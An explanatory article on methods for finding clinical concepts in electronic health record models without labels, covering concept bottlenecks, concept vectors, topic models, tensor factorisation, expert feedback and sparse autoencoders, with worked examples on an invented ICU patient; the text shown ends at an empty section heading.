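# Discovering clinical concepts in health record models without labels, and testing whether clinicians can trust them

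## Health records, predictive models and clinical concepts

An electronic health record (EHR) is the stored history of a patient's care: diagnosis codes, laboratory values, vital signs, drugs, procedures and the notes that staff write. Hospitals keep it to run care and bill for it. Researchers also train neural networks on large collections of these records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function. These models turn a record into a list of numbers that no clinician can read, then use the list to calculate a risk. Researchers try to restate the list as clinical concepts, in terms that doctors already use, such as "shock on vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure) or "worsening kidney function". In one family of methods, called unsupervised discovery, they try to do this without having experts label examples of the concepts.

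### From a record to a risk score

The table gives the first day of an invented patient in an intensive care unit (ICU).

| Hours since admission | Entry | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Woman, aged 71 | Demographics |
| 1.5 | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, lactate 3.8 mmol/L | Laboratory |
| 2 | Vancomycin, intravenous | Drug |
| 4 | Mean arterial pressure 58 mmHg | Vital sign |
| 4.5 | Norepinephrine infusion started | Drug |
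| 9 | Creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | Laboratory |
| 11 | "Bilateral infiltrates on chest film" | Radiology note |
| 21 | Creatinine 2.4 mg/dL, urine output low | Laboratory, vital sign |
| After discharge | Codes for sepsis and acute kidney failure | Diagnosis codes |

Most data in a health record arrive at irregular intervals. A monitor may record blood pressure every few minutes, while the laboratory reports creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood) three times in a day. Whether something is recorded at all can also be informative. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives the examples of a test that is missing because the clinician thought it unnecessary and a diagnosis that appears only because billing required it. Wards draw routine blood early in the morning, so a sample taken at another hour often means that somebody was worried.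 *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites evidence that the hour of a test order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. A model trained on records therefore learns about both the patient and the staff's suspicions.

Much of the research uses three public databases of de-identified records. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult ICU patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) presents its successor from the same hospital. MIMIC-IV now holds about 94,000 ICU stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database with language models. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) introduced the eICU database, which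 covers more than 200,000 ICU admissions across the United States. Because both MIMIC databases come from one hospital, testing a MIMIC-III model on eICU is a harder test of whether its findings generalize than testing it on MIMIC-IV.

Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, describe a model that takes in such a stream of events without first averaging it into regular time steps. It is a foundation model: a large model trained on broad unlabelled data and then put to many tasks. Take the creatinine of hour 9. The model receives it as an event with seven attributes, among them a name (creatinine), a value (1.7), a unit (mg/dL) and a time (0.375 days after admission). Each attribute becomes a vector of 512 numbers, and the seven vectors add up to one vector for the event. A transformer, a network in which each event's vector can draw on the vectors of other events, then updates them all,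 so that the 1.7 can take on a different meaning after a 1.1 than after a 3.0. A weighted average condenses the whole stay into one final vector *z*. This is the patient's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents her. For each outcome a last layer computes

risk = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *z*, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The radiology note plays no part, because PULSE-ICU reads only structured events.

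Jang and colleagues first hid 30% of the events of each type and trained the network to fill them in from the rest, which needs no labels. They then trained it to predict 18 outcomes from the first 24 hours of each stay, leaving a 12-hour gap before the prediction period. On MIMIC-IV, PULSE-ICU reached an AUC of 0.887 for death in hospital. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before any retraining, the AUC fell to an average of about 0.65 on outside databases, which recorded far fewer variables.

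A good AUC doesn't make the embedding easier to interpret. Nothing in the training ties the 207th number of *z* to the kidneys, and a clinical state may lie along a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many of the numbers. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* adds that a single embedding combines everything known about a patient into one measure of similarity. The patients who resemble a 75-year-old woman on diuretics in ways that matter for predicting AKI may not be the ones who resemble her in ways that matter for predicting heart failure.

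### Why a score for each input is not a concept

The older way to explain a prediction is to score each input separately. Occlusion replaces an input with a neutral value and measures how much the predicted risk changes. A gradient measures how fast the predicted risk changes when the input changes slightly. Either method can produce a statement such as "creatinine at hour 9 mattered".

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, applied both occlusion and gradients to a model that used 70,770 input variables from MIMIC-III to predict acute kidney injury (AKI) within 48 hours. The two rankings of the top 15 inputs had little in common beyond serum creatinine. Occlusion ranked a warming blanket first, followed by two entries about nitric oxide equipment, while gradients ranked a vitamin capsule for kidney patients first. Seeing creatinine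 is reassuring, but it is part of the definition of AKI and gives a doctor nothing to act on. For one patient at the time of antibiotic treatment, the top ten inputs by gradient included vancomycin, heart rate and respiratory rate. A clinician can infer an infection from these, but she has to make that inference herself.

A clinical concept is a finding, state or process that clinicians recognise, call by the same name and can check in a patient. For example, "kidney function is worsening" describes both the rise in creatinine from 1.1 to 1.7 to 2.4 and the fall in urine output. No single entry in the table shows this, and a creatinine of 1.7 alone could equally come from a patient with stable chronic kidney disease.

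### Who defines the concepts

A team can work with clinical concepts in three ways. In the first, experts define the concepts and label examples, and the team builds the predictor on those labels. In the second, experts define the concepts and the team tests whether an already trained model represents them. In the third, a method searches the data or the model without expert help, and experts review only what it returns.

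The standard design for labelled concepts is the concept bottleneck model, introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). One network, *g*, maps the input *x* to a handful of concept values, and another, *f*, maps those values to the outcome. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the input affects it only through the concepts. Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-ray examples, for which radiologists had graded ten signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Predicting the severity of arthritis through these signs gave an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, however, using concepts raised the error from 17.5% to 19.9%. The advantage for users is that they can correct the concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that one value, and the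 predicted severity changes with it.

This approach needs labels, which in health records a written rule can sometimes supply with little effort. For one of their outcomes, Jang and colleagues count a patient as in shock if lactate is at least 2 mmol/L and mean arterial pressure is at most 65 mmHg, or if the patient receives a vasopressor. The patient in the table meets both criteria. The vasopressor criterion detects a doctor's decision. Experts have used similar rules to build severity scores, organ-failure scores, sepsis timings and lists of chronic disease for MIMIC-III. *Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes that work as resource-intensive and such concepts as limited in their power to predict the course of an individual patient.

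When no rule can assign a label, someone has to read the charts. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure that hospitals often don't record with a diagnosis code. An expert clinician reviewed the notes, radiology reports and heart scans of 1,953 patients from MIMIC-IV to give each patient a single yes-or-no diagnosis. Labeling ten concepts, and updating those labels as each patient's state changes from hour to hour, would take many times the effort.

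A fixed list of concepts can also omit relevant findings. The first model that Narain and colleagues built to diagnose ARDS had 14 concepts, all computed from structured data (organ-failure scores and the number of earlier lung diseases). It missed a patient whose notes described pneumonia and infiltrates in both lungs, and it wrongly diagnosed ARDS in another whose notes pointed to heart failure, because the list didn't include these findings. When a language model extracted such findings from the notes as further concepts, the share of true cases found among 50 new patients rose from 57% to 95%. Part of that gain was to be expected, because the clinician who set the labels had read the same kinds of document, and one of the added concepts was the language model's own impression of whether the patient had ARDS. Still, the example shows that a bottleneck can use only the concepts someone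 chose to include. Narain and colleagues also see an incomplete list as a cause of concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information about the outcome beyond its stated meaning.

### Testing a trained model for a chosen concept

Mincu and colleagues avoided labelling a training set by starting from a model that was already trained. The model was a recurrent network, which reads a record hour by hour and carries information forward. Although much of the later work uses transformers, their study set out clearly which questions one can ask about a concept inside a record model. They used the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues had devised in 2018 for images.

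The procedure starts with two groups of patients. For the concept "acute kidney injury" (AKI), the researchers used simple rules to select 161 admissions in total, some in which normal kidney function deteriorated to stage 2 injury and others without AKI as controls. They matched the controls for age, sex, length of stay and death in hospital so that these differences would not affect the comparison. They then recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers in each layer, over the 24 hours before the injury, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The concept vector *v* is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest.

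Three measurements follow. If the classifier beats versions trained on shuffled labels, the model encodes the concept. If the activations of a patient have moved in the direction of *v* over the past day, the concept is present in her. For influence, Mincu and colleagues took the gradient of the predicted risk with respect to the activations and multiplied it by *v*:

sensitivity at hour *t* = ∇*h*(*a*ₜ) · *v*,

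where *a*ₜ is the activation vector at that hour and *h* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the risk. A positive number means that a small push in the concept's direction would raise the risk. Repeating the calculation at every hour gives a curve over the stay. A concept can be present without influencing anything, which is why the measurements have to be separate.

On artificial data with two planted concepts, each tied to its own outcome, the sensitivity scores identified the right concept for each outcome. On MIMIC-III, where the model's AUC was 0.798, results were weaker for the more interesting concepts. "AKI" separated well and always raised the predicted risk, as expected for a concept that is nearly the outcome itself. The concept for anti-inflammatory painkillers that can harm the kidneys compared AKI patients who had and had not received them. Its classifier beat chance,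 but accuracy fell from 80% in the first layer to 60% in the third, and the concept's effect on predictions was small and unclear. "Antibiotics", a stand-in for serious infection, had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73 and influenced the predicted risk. Results for "Sex" were no better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn that this does not prove the model ignores sex, because a badly chosen time window or too mixed a group of patients would produce the same result.

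They also warn that positive findings can mislead, because a user who expects a concept can keep adjusting the groups until it appears. The search can only confirm or fail to confirm concepts on the user's list. Koh and colleagues had found a related limit with knee X-rays, where an ordinary network did not represent the radiologists' ten signs in an easily readable form. When they used linear classifiers to read the signs from that network, the error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

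Discovery methods do not start from a list of concepts. According to *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), researchers turned to bottleneck models without concept labels because the original kind needs dense annotation. Other methods work on a model that has already been trained. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, to a model that predicts death in MIMIC-III. It reports units that appear to represent vasopressor dependence, metabolic acidosis and acute kidney injury (AKI). Such a unit is only a candidate concept until someone has tested what it means, so the experts' work now comes at the end of the project instead of the start.

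### Four questions about any concept

Papers in this field often answer one of four questions about a concept and write as if they had answered them all: whether it predicts the outcome, whether the model uses it, whether it reappears when the team retrains the model from another random start or on another sample, and whether a clinician recognises it. The cases above show that a yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others.

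A blood test taken at an unusual hour predicts death, but its timing reflects how the ward works as much as the patient's condition. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model uses, and its clinical plausibility is how well it agrees with medical knowledge. A concept can have either without the other. Every kidney specialist would recognise exposure to anti-inflammatory painkillers as relevant to kidney failure, and Mincu and colleagues' model encoded it, but the model's predictions hardly depended on it. Removing the warming blanket changed the predicted risk more than removing any other input, but no doctor would use it to explain kidney failure.

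Concept vectors only partly answer the question about retraining, which concerns stability. Mincu and colleagues refitted their classifiers on a hundred resamplings of the patients, which shows how much a direction depends on the examples chosen. It would take a different experiment to test whether a second network, trained from scratch to the same AUC, would contain the same direction. As for recognition, a clinician assessed their concepts and results on MIMIC-III. Mincu and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether such explanations would help doctors choose an action or benefit patients.

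## Learning concepts directly from patient records

Researchers can look for concepts directly in patient records instead of testing a trained model for concepts on a list. One method groups codes, drugs, tests and words that tend to occur in the same patients. Another trains a predictor with a small middle layer of units, without labels that define what each unit means. Researchers developed both methods well before 2025.

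### Grouping entries that occur together

A phenotype is a set of codes, drugs and findings that mark a disease or patient state in the record. Experts usually write phenotypes as rules. In *Summarizing the Patient Record & Modeling Diseases from EHR Observations*, Elhadad counted 42 diseases in a shared library of such rules and wanted a method that could handle up to 1,000. *Discriminative and Distinct Phenotyping by Constrained Tensor Factorization* notes that phenotypes written at one institution often do not transfer easily to another.

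Pivovarov, Perotte and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Probabilistic Phenotypes from Heterogeneous EHR Data*, introduced UPhenome, which learns phenotypes with a topic model. Researchers first built topic models to summarise collections of documents. A topic is a group of words that tend to appear together, and a document mixes several topics. In UPhenome the document is a patient's record, the topics are phenotypes, and the "words" are of four kinds: actual words from the notes, drugs, laboratory tests and billing codes. The model treats every record as if it had come about in this way:

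1. The patient has a mixture of phenotypes, for example 60% septic shock, 30% kidney failure and 10% diabetes.
2. Each phenotype has four lists of probabilities, one for each kind of entry. Under diabetes, metformin has a high probability among the drugs and phenytoin a low one.
3. For each entry, chance picks a phenotype from the patient's mixture and then an entry from that phenotype's list.

No hospital produces records like this, of course. The point of the story is that a computer can run it backwards and look for the mixtures and lists that would make the actual records likely. UPhenome does this by Gibbs sampling. Every entry starts in a random phenotype, and the program then goes through the entries again and again, drawing a new phenotype for each. In the standard form of the rule, the probability that entry *w* of patient *d* goes to phenotype *k* is proportional to

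(*n*(*d*,*k*) + α) × (*n*(*k*,*w*) + β) / (*n*(*k*) + β*V*).

Here *n*(*d*,*k*) is the number of the patient's other entries currently assigned to phenotype *k*, *n*(*k*,*w*) is how often *w* is assigned to *k* across all patients, *n*(*k*) is the total number of entries in *k* of the same kind as *w*, and *V* is the number of different entries of that kind. The small constants α and β keep any probability from falling to zero.

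When the invented ICU patient's norepinephrine infusion is assigned to a phenotype, six of her other entries might be in "septic shock" and two in "heart surgery", with norepinephrine making up 5% of the drug entries in the first phenotype and 8% in the second. With α at 0.1, the weights are 6.1 × 0.05 = 0.305 and 2.1 × 0.08 = 0.168, so the infusion goes to septic shock with a probability of 64%. Although the drug is more typical of heart surgery, septic shock is more likely because it contains more of her other entries. Each draw changes the counts used for the next one, and over many rounds, entries that occur in the same patients end up in the same phenotypes.

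Elhadad, who also worked on UPhenome, describes a run with 250 phenotypes and 7,000 rounds of sampling. The data came from 18,697 ICU patients in MIMIC and, separately, 9,828 outpatients in New York. The ICU records contained 13 million words and 7.5 million laboratory tests. One phenotype combined the words "diabetes" and "metformin" with six diabetes drugs and the code for type 2 diabetes. Another combined "subdural" and "hematoma" with the anti-seizure drug phenytoin and with codes for bleeding in the head and accidental falls. The link between falls and head injuries came entirely from the records of patients who had both.

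The laboratory lists are less impressive because UPhenome counts which tests the staff performed and ignores the results. Glucose, potassium and sodium appear in the phenotypes for diabetes, head injury and heart-valve disease. If a patient's creatinine rises from 1.1 to 2.4 over three tests, the model records only that three creatinine tests were done. Since a topic model also discards the order of entries, it could pick up "worsening kidney function" only indirectly, through words, drugs and codes. *Inferring multimodal latent topics from electronic health records* presents a later topic model, MixEHR, that partly addresses this problem. It models laboratory results together with a marker for whether each result is missing, so both the value and the staff's decision to test can help define a topic.

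### Matrices and tensors

Matrix factorisation does a similar job with algebra. The researcher puts the records into a table *A*, with a row for each patient and a column for each code or drug, and looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

*A* ≈ *XY*.

Each row of *Y* is a candidate phenotype, a set of weights on the codes and drugs. Each row of *X* gives the amount of every phenotype in one patient. *Learning endometriosis phenotypes from patient-generated data* explains that the choice of error measure and penalty determines which familiar method results. For example, squared error without a penalty is equivalent to principal components analysis. Principal components can have negative weights, and a phenotype that contains "minus 0.4 insulin" is hard to interpret, so researchers often require every weight to be zero or more. Topic models are similar, but their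 weights are probabilities. MixEHR, for example, is a topic model that factorises seven MIMIC-III tables at once, including notes, prescriptions and laboratory results, using the same patient weights for all seven.

A patient-by-entry table doesn't record which drug went with which diagnosis. If a patient has diabetes and pneumonia and receives insulin and an antibiotic, the table holds four unconnected counts. Tensor factorisation keeps the pairs by adding a third axis. The cell *T*(*i*,*j*,*k*) then counts how often patient *i* received drug *k* alongside diagnosis *j*, and the method approximates it as

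*T*(*i*,*j*,*k*) ≈ Σᵣ *a*(*i*,*r*) × *b*(*j*,*r*) × *c*(*k*,*r*).

Each value of *r* is a candidate phenotype with its own weights on patients, diagnoses and drugs. The third axis can also be time. The method depends on pairing diagnoses with drugs accurately, but records seldom state which diagnosis a drug was for, and two entries from the same visit may be unrelated.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center applied tensor factorisation to the records of more than 12,000 patients, going back at least ten years before a diagnosis of heart disease. They found 1,068 phenotypes and 14 patient subtypes, according to Health Data Management's *AI, EHRs uncover phenotypes shedding new light on heart disease*. A clinical team would need a long time just to read a thousand candidate phenotypes, so extracting them from the data is clearly not the bottleneck.

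### How clinicians judged the phenotypes

Physicians evaluated UPhenome's phenotypes in three ways. They scored coherence on a scale from "un-interpretable" to "great", judged whether each phenotype described a single disease, a mix of diseases or no disease, and compared the phenotypes with those of an ordinary topic model. Elhadad reports that they preferred UPhenome's phenotypes 80.4% of the time. This is good evidence for giving each kind of data its own list of probabilities, but physicians could prefer UPhenome's phenotypes to the topic model's without being willing to use them.

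Pivovarov and colleagues also tried to replace the physicians with a formula. Normalised pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two entries occur together than they would by chance:

NPMI(*a*,*b*) = log[*p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))] / −log *p*(*a*,*b*).

The score is 0 for unrelated entries and 1 for entries that always occur together. According to *The Revival of the Notes Field*, a review of work on clinical notes, it had little correlation with the clinicians' judgements. A phenotype made of routine tests can score well without describing any illness, because tests such as sodium and potassium usually come from the same blood panel. *Phenotype Instance Verification and Evaluation Tool (PIVET)* argues that researchers should publish some measure of clinical meaning with each phenotype, and proposes gathering the evidence from medical literature on the web.

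Even a phenotype that clinicians recognise at once may not describe a patient's condition. In a study of chronic kidney disease that Elhadad summarises, a model used 50 topics from clinical notes to help predict which patients would get worse. Topics about heart failure, diabetes and dialysis were associated with higher risk, as expected. One topic associated with lower risk included "flu", "colonoscopy" and "vaccine", and another was about the illnesses and deaths of relatives. The first is easy to name (Elhadad calls it "health maintenance") and helps prediction, but it reflects attendance for preventive care, and ordering a colonoscopy would not treat a patient's kidney disease.

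### Starting from diseases that already have names

Recent work has mostly tried to avoid topics without names. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PheCode-guided multi-modal topic modeling of electronic health records improves disease incidence prediction*, begin with 1,213 PheCodes, groups of diagnosis codes that experts defined for genetic research. For each group, they fit two bell curves to the patients' code counts, which gives every patient a starting weight for that disease. Each topic has one list of diagnosis codes limited to the expert group and another that includes every diagnosis code in the data, and the model learns how often to draw from each. Drugs and procedures have no expert list, so they join a topic because they occur in the same patients as its diagnosis codes.

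Yang and colleagues trained the model on UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, and illustrated the result with six topics. The drugs and procedures in a topic are a better test of it than the diagnosis codes, because the type 2 diabetes topic, for example, started from the codes for type 2 diabetes. Insulin was the top-weighted drug for type 1 diabetes and metformin for type 2, while the topic for diabetic eye disease included laser treatment of the retina. Risk scores from the topics also predicted later diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and leukaemia.

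A model that starts from a list of known diseases can't easily find one that isn't on the list. *MixEHR-Nest* (2024) instead looks for several subtypes within each of more than 1,500 known phenotypes, using MIMIC-III and a second large dataset. *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning* (Mayer, Lactaoen and colleagues, 2025) also combines existing knowledge with a search that doesn't use labels.

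Searching without a list of known concepts can still find what the codes miss. *Unsupervised Discovery of Clinical Disease Signatures* (2024) describes 2,000 signatures, patterns that the method attributes to hidden causes, learned from 9,195 variables in 269,099 records. The researchers used them to predict which patients with a single lung nodule and no history of cancer would have a malignancy within three years. The signatures separated the two groups better than the original variables did, although the method learned them without any information about this task. In many of the patients with cancer, signatures of an apparently undiagnosed tumour were present before anyone had found the nodule. If this result holds up elsewhere, it is the best argument for searching without a list.

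Few such phenotypes have entered the shared libraries where researchers get their definitions. *A Systematic Review to Summarize and Critically Appraise Existing Phenotype Libraries* found that two of these libraries, CIPHER and OHDSI, support using machine learning to help discover phenotypes, but the phenotypes they store are still rules defined by people.

### A predictor with an unlabelled concept layer

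The second procedure starts from an outcome. It keeps the architecture of a concept bottleneck model and drops the concept labels. One part, *p*(*c*|*x*), gives the probability of each combination of concepts *c* for a patient with record *x*. The other part, *p*(*y*|*c*), gives the probability of the outcome *y* for each combination. Together they predict

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*c*) *p*(*c*|*x*),

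where the sum runs over all combinations. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 of them. Training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome, averaged over patients:

loss = −[*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)],

where *ŷ* is the predicted probability that *y* is 1. With concept labels, a second term would penalise wrong values of *c*. Without them, *c* affects the loss only through the prediction, and any concepts that predict equally well are equally good. Some of the alternatives are trivial. A unit for "low blood pressure" can turn into one for "blood pressure not low" if its weight changes sign and the constant adjusts. Others divide up the patients quite differently, for reasons that a later section takes up.

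Self-explaining networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, add conditions that narrow the choice. The prediction is a weighted sum of concepts,

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ θᵢ(*x*) *h*ᵢ(*x*),

where *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of concept *i* and θᵢ(*x*) is its weight for this particular input. Because the weights can differ between patients, the network can be more flexible than an ordinary regression. The loss then has three additions. A second network must reconstruct the input from the concepts, so the concepts have to retain information about the patient and can't merely encode the risk. A sparsity penalty keeps most concepts near zero for any one input, which leaves fewer to read. The last addition keeps the weights from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

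The reason for that last penalty is clear from the gradient of the prediction:

∇*f* = Σᵢ θᵢ∇*h*ᵢ + Σᵢ *h*ᵢ∇θᵢ.

The first sum is the change that comes through the concepts. The second comes from changes in the weights, which a reader of the explanation would not see. If the second sum were large, a slightly higher lactate could reverse the weight on "shock" while the concept's value stayed the same. The penalty pushes the second sum towards zero, so that close to a given patient the model behaves like a regression with fixed weights. It does not ensure that retraining the model would produce the same concepts.

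Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the design on datasets including handwritten digits and tables about criminal defendants. Health records pose a problem for the reconstruction term because much of a record is routine. A network that has to rebuild the whole input may use its concepts to represent standard blood panels, which fill much of the record but mean little. No term in these losses refers to medicine, so a person has to supply the medical meaning.

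### Asking an expert about inputs instead of patients

Reading a chart to decide whether a patient had anxiety takes much longer than deciding whether the drug lorazepam belongs under "anxiety". Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) built a method on this difference in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*. Each concept is a list of entries, and a patient has the concept if her record contains at least one of them. An ordinary logistic regression predicts the outcome from the concepts.

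The expert starts each list with one obvious entry, such as the code for generalised anxiety. The program then proposes another entry, and the expert accepts or rejects it. To choose a proposal, the program calculates how accurate the predictions would be if each unused entry were added to the list, and keeps the top 5%. It then proposes the one the expert seems most likely to accept, based on how often it occurs in the same patients as entries she has already accepted or rejected. The program refits the regression after each acceptance.

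Both criteria are necessary. Adding a code for insomnia to the "anxiety" concept might improve prediction, since both conditions affect psychiatric treatment, but the concept would then no longer mean anxiety. Similarity alone finds entries similar to the first one but misses separate groups of patients who belong to the same concept. For example, a diabetes concept that starts with a type 1 entry could miss patients with type 2.

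Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on 9,802 patients with depression from a hospital in the Boston area. The task was to predict which patients would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. Each concept got ten proposals. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Accuracy of concepts | Accuracy of outcome |
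|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts or rejects entries | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Expert labels patients | 0.598 | 0.581 |
| Topic model with expert feedback | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Neural network without concepts | – | 0.635 |
| Random forest without concepts | – | 0.670 |

For the same number of questions, feedback on entries produced much more accurate concepts than labels on patients. All the models predicted poorly, and those using the readable concepts scored six points lower than the random forest. The "expert" in these tests was a program that accepted every entry on a list Lage and Doshi-Velez had written after talking to a psychiatrist. Its answers contained no uncertainty or mistakes, so the concept accuracies are probably higher than they would be with a human expert.

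A companion paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, describes a session with a real psychiatrist, who worked on concepts for insomnia, anxiety and overweight. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous", except for entries that clearly go with a concept but may not be part of it, such as type 2 diabetes for "overweight". In the final model, the overweight concept included a diabetes drug and two codes for type 2 diabetes, so a thin patient with diabetes could count as overweight. Each entry had seemed reasonable enough to accept, but the full list no longer matched the concept's name. Lage and Doshi-Velez had raised this possibility, and one interview can't show how common it is.

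### Offering several sets of concepts

An expert may not know in advance which concepts matter. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, a workshop paper by Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), therefore uses a program to find several complete sets of concepts that predict about equally well. The expert then chooses among them.

The first step is to draw many versions of the model. Brown and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through possible settings of the parameters and visits those that fit the data more often. In each version, both *p*(*c*|*x*) and *p*(*y*|*c*) are logistic regressions. Next comes a filter that discards every version whose accuracy is below a threshold. Many of the survivors are near copies of one another, so the last step selects a small and varied group from them. It begins with a random survivor and repeatedly adds

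the candidate *c* for which min *D*(*c*, *p*) over all *p* already chosen is largest.

*D* measures how much two sets of concepts disagree about the patients, for instance by counting the yes-or-no values that differ. Each newly proposed set is thus as far as possible from the closest set already in the group. If the expert likes a single concept, the program can keep it and draw new sets that include it.

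Brown and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they knew every valid set of concepts. The data had 1,200 points in six clusters, which a model could classify correctly with any of seven sets of three concepts. Among 20 proposals, the greedy selection found six of the seven sets with each of two distance measures, five with a third, and only one with cosine distance. K-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar items, also found only one. They suspect that the centre of a K-means cluster can fall between two valid concepts and match neither. The greedy selection can therefore recover most of the valid sets if the distance measure suits the problem.

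The test on MIMIC-III used five vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation) at 2,252 points in time. Every selection method found four of the five "true" concepts among 20 single-concept proposals, missing only blood pressure. A proposal counted as a match only if its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at least 0.9.

Brown and colleagues defined each of these five concepts as a threshold on a single vital sign, not as a clinical judgement, and no clinician took part in the test. They defined the outcome as at least two thresholds crossed, so it depended on exactly the concepts that the method had to find. It is hard to imagine an easier case in real health records, yet the method still missed one of the five. "Septic shock", which combines laboratory values, vital signs and drugs over several hours, would be far harder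 to find.

The other results from MIMIC-III are mixed. When Brown and colleagues asked for complete sets of concepts, the correct explanation appeared within the first three proposals. This seems to conflict with the failure to find blood pressure, but a set passed if each of its concepts matched a different threshold, so a set with fewer than five concepts may have passed without blood pressure. The method is also meant to let an expert build on a good concept by fixing it and searching for the rest. When the breathing-rate concept was fixed, the search found only one or two of the other four.

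### When to use which

Topic models and factorisation suit work with no single outcome to predict, such as finding patients for a study, looking for subtypes of a disease, or describing a hospital's population. Researchers can then reuse the same phenotypes for many later predictions, as the lung-cancer result shows. If the diseases of interest already have codes, a model that starts from those codes saves most of the effort of naming topics. An open search makes more sense when researchers suspect that the codes are missing something and have clinicians with time to sort through hundreds of candidates.

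A concept layer is the better choice when there is one outcome and the team wants every prediction to pass through concepts that a user can inspect and correct. An expert can define those concepts with little effort if the inputs have readable names, as codes and drugs do, and she already knows roughly which concepts she wants. If she doesn't, she can choose among proposed sets, though so far this has worked only with a handful of inputs and thresholds that the researchers had planted. Neither a topic model nor a concept layer will explain a predictor that a hospital already runs. A topic model describes the records, and a concept layer is part of a new model that the hospital would have to train and test in place of the old one.

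## Extracting concepts from a trained record model with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can help explain a predictor that a hospital already runs, because it works on the predictor's embeddings and leaves the predictor unchanged. It splits each embedding into directions, each of which is active at some strength on a given input. A direction together with its strength is called a feature, and the full set of learned features is the autoencoder's dictionary.

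The method assumes that each patient is in only a few clinical states at a time, even though a large collection of records covers thousands. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single text or image contains very few. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers, whereas a sparse one uses more numbers than the input had but sets almost all of them to zero for any one input. This should allow each number to stand for one concept, unlike the numbers in the original embedding.

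### The encoder, the selection rule and the decoder

Let *h* be the embedding of one event in a record, for example a creatinine result, after the model has combined it with what came before. The encoder computes a score, or pre-activation, for every feature:

*a* = *W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ.

A selection rule called TopK keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the others to zero:

*z* = TopK(*a*, *K*).

The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from what is left:

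*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature, so *ĥ* is a constant plus *K* directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise the reconstruction loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers.

Take a dictionary of four features with *K* = 2. If the pre-activations are (0.2, 3.1, 1.4, −0.5), TopK keeps 3.1 and 1.4, and *z* becomes (0, 3.1, 1.4, 0). Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, the second feature points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the third points in the direction (1, 0), and the constant is zero. The decoder then gives

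3.1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.4 × (1, 0) = (3.26, 2.48).

If the original embedding was (3.4, 2.4), the loss is 0.14² + 0.08², or about 0.026. The first feature's score of 0.2 has no effect on the result.

This loss includes no medical knowledge or patient outcomes. Clinical patterns can still emerge because *K* allows only a few features to be active for each embedding. If norepinephrine, low blood pressure and high lactate together produce the same pattern in thousands of embeddings, giving that pattern its own direction takes one feature instead of three. Routine blood panels can get their own features in the same way, just as they can take up concepts in a self-explaining network.

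An older version of the method has no fixed *K*. It adds a penalty to the loss instead:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|.

A larger λ pushes more features to zero. The penalty lets a complicated event use more features than a simple one, but researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error, and the penalty also shrinks the strengths of the remaining features. TopK directly controls the number of active features. Peng and colleagues describe a common form that also sets any negative score among the top *K* to zero.

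### Choosing a layer, a dictionary size and K

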